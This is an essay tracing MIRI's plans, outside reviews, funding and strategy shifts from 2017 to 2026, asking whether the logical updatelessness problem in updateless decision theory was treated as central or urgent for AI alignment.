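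Another reader proposed being updateless about observations while updating on every calculation. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It would lose money if Omega often used digits of pi, but the reader saw no reason to expect this and thought the agent could commit itself in other ways when it had to. Soto objected that the line between observing and calculating may not be sharp, and that an agent that gives up the advantages of early commitment may meet agents that kept them. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, probably by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, takes much the same position as the reader (*Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform* lists a comment on the essay from December 2025). The commenter would keep to a prior about physics and learn about logic, and expected a formal condition already in use to imply something like Eventual Learning, but had not yet proved it.

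Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, objected to UDT on practical grounds. Wyeth argued that a prior is only a mistaken belief unless it captures something about the world, and that an agent that updates can hope to correct it. An agent that is updateless about mathematics may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about a calculation, so he would not build a robot that way. He also found that updateless decision theorists disagree about how far back in time the prior should be set. Some would set it before the agent existed, since its creator may have predicted its behaviour when deciding whether to build it.

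Wyeth's alternative was an agent that uses everything it knows now to decide which commitments to make from now on. This is Son of X again, with evidential decision theory as X. Wyeth thought this agent would do about as well as UDT except around the time of its creation, when it might rewrite itself while it still knew almost nothing. He hoped an agent would usually have to learn a lot of mathematics before concluding that it should rewrite itself. If not, its designers would have to keep it from changing its code until it knew more, or be able to undo the changes and restart it.

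## Organisational records and outside reviews: what the placement meant for priorities

*Embedded Agency* includes logical updatelessness among its open problems. A reader could have concluded from this that the problem was central to decision theory, that making AI safe depended on solving it soon, or that MIRI would keep people working on it. Each conclusion needs separate evidence, because a problem can be central to a theory that nobody needs soon, and researchers can think a problem urgent but work on something else if they see no way to solve it in time. MIRI's plans, reviews and appeals to donors from 2017 to 2026 bear on all three conclusions, as do the judgments of outsiders who had to decide whether this kind of research was worth funding or doing.

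### Plans and progress scores in 2017 and 2018

In December 2017, eleven months before the Embedded Agency series was completed, MIRI (2017) told donors that its recent work had "focused heavily on open problems in decision theory" and on related questions about agents embedded in their environment. It gave counterfactuals as its example of a concept that theorists still had to make precise. (A comment under the forum copy, *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), gives the update's date as 1 December.)

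The appeal comes closest to logical updatelessness under another heading, world-models. MIRI was trying to devise a "Bayesian" variant of logical induction, in which the reasoner's beliefs on any day could be read as a prior conditioned on what it had learned. Such a variant might have supplied the prior that UDT needs and ordinary logical inductors lack. However, MIRI presented it as a project about beliefs, and the connection with updatelessness is an inference.

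MIRI also said in the appeal that it hoped to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, and expected its budget to grow from about $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019. Most of the growth was therefore meant for research that programmers could speed up, which did not include decision theory.

MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions*, dated 31 March, lists five central problems in decision theory: counterfactuals, updatelessness, coordination, extortion and reflective stability. Demski and Garrabrant's list of seven, published that autumn, has "logical updatelessness" in place of "updatelessness". MIRI probably meant much the same by both, since UDT already dealt with the simplest cases of ordinary observation. But the March plan cites *The Happy Dance Problem*, which is about ordinary uncertainty, as recent work, so the earlier term may have covered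 ordinary uncertainty as well.

The plan also scores each research area from 1, for limited progress, to 5, for sizable progress. Garrabrant made the predictions for 2018.

| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Prediction for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded world-models | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Robust delegation | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Subsystem alignment | not scored | not scored | not scored | 2 |

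MIRI said the predictions should give a rough idea of how it planned to divide its researchers' attention. By that measure, decision theory tied with world-models as the top priority in 2018. The scores don't measure the priority of any single problem, because each mainly reflects the importance of the best results in its area that year. They also leave out research that MIRI didn't expect to publish soon.

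MIRI's *2017 in Review* appeared on 28 November 2018, a few weeks after the Embedded Agency series ended. The decision theory results it listed as the most significant of 2017 included a solution to a version of the converse Lawvere problem in topology and the development of cooperative oracles, imaginary devices that help agents who are reasoning about each other avoid bad joint outcomes. MIRI also reported a better understanding of how causal and evidential decision theory are related. The review didn't mention Garrabrant's model of the hidden bit, his post on robust delegation or Demski's on policy selection, all from 2017. The omission is weak evidence about what MIRI thought important, because a list of results favours solved problems over those only described.

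The same review names five research staff hired in 2017. Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton were engineers. Demski, Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat had all worked on logical updatelessness or on the flaws in logical inductors that give rise to it. So MIRI now employed much of the small group that understood the problem, though it didn't say this was why it hired them.

Together, these documents support the claim that the problem was central to decision theory as MIRI understood it. An exchange on the Alignment Forum also supports this claim. When a reader asked about the biggest unsolved issues for UDT, the reply began with UDT's poor fit with logical induction.

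However, this judgment came from a small group of people. Rice and Manheim (2022) observed in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* that academic philosophers working on decision theory mostly compare its causal and evidential forms, and that no academic discipline had fully evaluated MIRI's programme.

### Studying agents to remove confusion

MIRI didn't expect anyone to install UDT in an AI system. In *2018 Update*, which several colleagues helped to write, Soares (2018) called the aim of the institute's research "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. As an example, he wrote that at ten he couldn't make sense of the idea that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, or say what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. By twenty he could, because he had learned concepts that mathematicians had worked out.

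Soares used logical induction as his example from MIRI's own work. A few years earlier, nobody there could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle, and now they could. He cared more about this progress than about any one theorem in the paper. He readily admitted that people who build machine learning systems had no use for logical induction, and said it wasn't meant for them.

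In 2018, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, gave a similar explanation of its interest in decision theory, which Rice and Manheim quote. He said that confusing issues such as counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination reveal gaps in the current understanding of good reasoning. MIRI was not trying to make sure that AI systems would follow a decision theory. Bensinger compared the situation to people trying to build a machine that reasons about probabilities when they don't know probability theory. They might produce one through enough trial and error, just as evolution produced people, but they couldn't tell in advance which designs were promising or trace a fault to its cause.

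If that is the purpose, a solution to logical updatelessness needn't be an algorithm that anyone would run. It would be useful to know under what conditions an agent that learns by calculating will want to replace its own way of deciding. A convincing argument that nobody should want full logical updatelessness, which several people have tried to give, would also remove some confusion.

The same reasoning makes it hard to say how urgent any one problem is. Replying to a critic in 2017, Soares wrote that particular open problems usually don't correspond in any simple way to particular ways an AI system could fail. He expected progress on the basic problems to help with many failures at once, including systems that deceive their programmers and systems whose goals change. MIRI could therefore argue for the research as a whole without claiming that any disaster would follow from leaving logical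 updatelessness unsolved.

### Dewey's assessment and Soares's reply

The critic was Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite doubts about its research. In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of highly reliable agent design, the part of the 2014 agenda that included decision theory.

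He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for this research, and eventually settled for a simple one. They argued that some advanced AI systems will be impossible to correct once they are capable enough. People who lack a satisfying account of how such a system should reason and decide will make many mistakes in designing it, and even small mistakes could be catastrophic, so it is safest to understand reasoning and decision-making first.

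Dewey agreed that the existing theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. He doubted that MIRI's research would help to prevent them, for three main reasons:

- *Lack of precedent.* He knew of no case in which someone had used a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning to predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. Even AIXI, a well-known mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, didn't seem to have been applied in this way.
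- *Few advocates.* The research had won less support among AI researchers than he would have expected if it were very promising. Some of them had been quick to take up other topics that MIRI had proposed, such as how to specify good goals.
- *A better alternative.* One could train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come out of a series of steps that people had each endorsed. Dewey based this largely on Christiano's work and thought it suited existing methods.

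He estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's research would significantly help people build aligned AI when advanced AI became possible, if there were little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for other research. The estimate would have been even lower if he hadn't respected the people at MIRI who disagreed with him. He still favoured funding some of the work because few others would do it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size at the time.

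Dewey had a higher opinion of the decision theory than of the programme as a whole. He was fairly sure that it was a significant advance in philosophy, mainly because the few philosophers he knew of who had seriously studied it thought so. He attributed its small following among other philosophers to poor communication and to MIRI's position outside academia. He didn't assess logical updatelessness separately, so his 10% isn't an estimate of its value.

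In his reply, Soares argued that AIXI was a poor test because it mostly combines ideas the field already used. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose basic theories helped later engineers choose the right tools. He also compared early design mistakes to the decision by the creators of the C programming language in the 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security flaws decades later.

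The argument from precedent seems especially hard to answer for logical updatelessness. Bayes' rule could help engineers because somebody had already stated it. Nobody has stated exactly what a logically updateless agent should do, even one with unlimited computing power, so the idea's practical value depends on a theory that may not exist. But the lack of an exact statement also fits MIRI's description of the subject as confused, and Dewey allowed that parts of the programme, such as logical uncertainty, might be necessary for reliable AI.

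Open Philanthropy renewed and increased its support later in 2017, partly because an outside reviewer had been very positive about logical induction. According to MIRI, Open Philanthropy paid out $1.25 million that year. Logical induction is a theory of belief, and the decision problem it left open is not among the reasons for the grant.

### UDT and AlphaGo

A commenter on the Alignment Forum who worked on machine learning raised a more specific objection. The commenter claimed, with some confidence, that UDT and logical induction have little to do with understanding AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, or OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. In the commenter's view, ordinary machine learning explains those systems better. With less confidence, the commenter claimed the same would be true of the first powerful AI systems.

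One reply pointed out that causal decision theory, game theory and probability theory had a good deal of influence on how people learned to build such programs. On this view, the question is whether the study of embedded agents could succeed as fully as those theories and become as influential. The commenter answered that this was unlikely if powerful AI came soon, because researchers would have to find the right theory, understand it in depth and use it to improve machine learning before someone built powerful AI by other means.

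The commenter also argued that waiting would do little harm if powerful AI could not be built without this theory, since nobody could then build it too early. Waiting would be a concern if people could build it without the theory and the result was a catastrophe. Even then, the commenter did not expect the first powerful systems to be much more capable than people. The commenter thought direct work on machine learning would be enough to make those systems safe, and that people could use them to help solve the theoretical problems before building anything stronger.

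Bensinger's explanation partly answers this, because MIRI had never said that UDT describes how AlphaGo works. He reported that Soares liked to say that building a rocket looks nothing like discovering gravity, but goes much better if the builders already know about gravity. This answers the first claim better than the second, because a theory that arrives after the launch can't help the rocket's designers. MIRI's leaders later gave lack of time as their reason for turning away from this research.

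### Four arguments for the research

By 2022 the debate had spread over many posts and comments, and people were defending the same research for different reasons. Rice and Manheim separated four arguments and collected the objections to each:

| Argument | What the research would have to provide | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some understanding that is useful for safety | It may also help people build dangerous AI sooner |
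| Deconfusion | Clearer ideas about minds and agents, with or without an exact theory | Inexact ideas are too far removed from real systems to help, and other research also reduces confusion |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe agent from scratch | There may be no such theory, or it may be too costly to apply |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | The same objections, against a more demanding goal |

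Wei Dai, who invented UDT, appears on both sides of the first row. He argued that decision theory helps people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures, but he also worried that it could speed up AI development. He had stopped working on decision theory, at least for a time, and in 2012 he gave this worry as a reason.

Bensinger, Soares, Yudkowsky and Demski had all made arguments much like the deconfusion argument. Demski also expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who defended the goal of predicting arbitrary agents, but critics sometimes wrote as if MIRI did, so some of the disagreement was about a claim MIRI hadn't made.

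Logical updatelessness matters most when the aim is to specify an agent precisely, because anyone who writes an agent from scratch has to decide which probabilities it will use to judge its policies. If the aim is only to be less confused, the problem is one source of confusion among many, and progress on another might be worth more.

Rice and Manheim also say that the whole programme deserves top priority only if AI safety matters, research on making machine learning safe is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the three stronger arguments holds. The urgency of logical updatelessness therefore depends partly on the prospects of unrelated research. Rice and Manheim don't say which arguments are right, but note that most people in the debate favoured pursuing several approaches at once.

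### MIRI's change of direction

In the *2018 Update*, dated 22 November, Soares wrote that embedded agency remained a major focus. The rest of the post was mostly about newer work, which had begun in 2017 and drew on ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares himself. This work aimed to find new foundations for optimisation that would be easier to understand and align than current machine learning, to make parts of a system's thinking transparent, and to run experiments on particular alignment problems. Soares listed UDT and logical induction among MIRI's past achievements. He also wrote that haste was essential in the whole effort to become less confused about alignment before advanced AI arrived.

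MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the work begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort, partly because it was moving too slowly. A MIRI employee later said in a discussion that the cutback applied to those newer directions, not to agent foundations. Even so, agent foundations did not become the main focus again. Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) described the support it received in 2021 and 2022 as smaller-scale.

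Malo Bourgon, who had become MIRI's chief executive, announced in that update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments might be persuaded to halt the development of AI smarter than people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some MIRI staff expected. One person at MIRI dissented in a footnote, arguing that research remained the institute's greater strength and that its experience with agent foundations could produce theoretical frameworks to support regulation.

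On 14 June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they had grown more pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. They still described the team's work as a real attempt at one of humanity's most important challenges.

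This is the closest thing to an official judgment on urgency, and it covers the team's work as a whole. MIRI's leaders had concluded that the research was too slow, which does not mean they thought the problems were unimportant. A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) thought the decision fitted badly with MIRI's own strategy. The commenter argued that the point of pausing AI development is to use the extra time, so MIRI should want someone working on the problems that the pause would leave time to solve.

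MIRI hasn't returned to the subject in its later strategy statements. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) still supported some alignment research but had shifted its focus to informing policymakers and the public. A year later, MIRI (2025) described two main teams, communications and governance, along with "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". It projected a 2026 budget of about $8 million, of which $2.3 million was for research, a category that included most of the governance work.

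The latest of these statements is MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (June 2026). Two large donations and the fundraiser had roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, and it planned to spend the money on new hires and ambitious projects, but it named no research topic. Other posts on its news page from around that time are about AI governance, China's willingness to cooperate and a new channel for AI news. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to explain why MIRI had no decision theory programme in 2026. The lack of time it cited in 2024 is a better explanation.

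MIRI's statements do not support the claim that logical updatelessness was urgent for alignment. Between 2017 and 2020 MIRI treated a general understanding of agents as urgent, and one can infer some urgency for each of the confusing issues Bensinger named. But MIRI never singled out logical updatelessness as a problem that people had to solve before building advanced AI.

### Work on the problem after 2018

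Research on logical updatelessness didn't visibly increase after *Embedded Agency* listed it. Between September 2016 and the end of 2017, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Demski and others produced at least seven public posts or papers on the topic. In the two years after the series ended, the main public contribution was Demski's 2019 post, in which he doubted that being updateless about mathematics made sense.

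Other questions in decision theory received more attention than logical updatelessness. MIRI's November 2018 newsletter listed the latest alignment posts, and those on decision theory were mostly about when causal and evidential decision theory agree.

Garrabrant's main public work in 2020 was on Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents that doesn't assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. According to MIRI, the posts on Cartesian frames dealt especially with subagents and time. The work on time is indirectly connected to updatelessness, because time causes trouble in decision theory when agents can act on predictions or proofs about their own choices.

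Demski chose four pieces as his highlights of that year. Two were about how to understand beliefs and preferences, and one of these partly explained logical induction. The third was a research agenda on learning human norms. The fourth argued against causal decision theory and was the only one he called a decision theory result. The projects MIRI itself found most interesting were Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of reasoning when the true environment may not be among one's hypotheses. MIRI thought infra-Bayesianism might apply to decision theory and to combining probability with logic, which could make it relevant to logical updatelessness, though MIRI didn't make that connection.

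Demski returned to the problem more directly in his 2023 work with Soto and again in his 2024 essay on open-minded UDT. After losing his job, he described his plans in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski 2024). He called tiling his main research programme and explained it as the question of when one intelligence can trust another, whether both are AI systems or one is a person. This programme led to his 2025 theorems on tiling, which don't cover learning by calculation.

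One researcher stayed interested in logical updatelessness, with help from a few others and long gaps between publications. There is no sign of a sustained MIRI programme on the problem. The listing is also unlikely to have prompted Demski's later work, since he had been writing about logical updatelessness since 2016.

The gaps may partly reflect secrecy. In the *2018 Update*, Soares announced that most of MIRI's results would stay private unless someone decided to release them, a policy MIRI had been moving towards since early 2017. He argued that researchers think more freely when they don't have to worry about how others might use an idea, that half-formed ideas are of little use to outsiders, and that a better understanding of agents might also help people build more powerful AI. He expected the policy to make it harder to get feedback, attract researchers and raise money. Because of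 this policy, the drop in public posts after 2018 doesn't prove that people had stopped working on the problem. In 2020 MIRI said that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

At least one unpublished result was on a closely related subject. While working mainly on the newer directions, Soares found a solution to the original version of the tiling problem. He said in 2018 that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". He didn't specify whether the agents in his solution learn by calculation, so it is unclear how far it bears on logical updatelessness.

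Demski later wrote that his years at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. Researchers there had assumed that something would happen if they found a good enough idea, but it was never clear to him what. Contrary to some colleagues, he thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the research considerably. He planned to work more openly.

MIRI may still hold private work on logical updatelessness, but it is unlikely to include a solution. Demski was on the Agent Foundations team until 2024 and would probably have known of one. In 2025 he and his co-authors still described the existing version of UDT for logical inductors as not very good.
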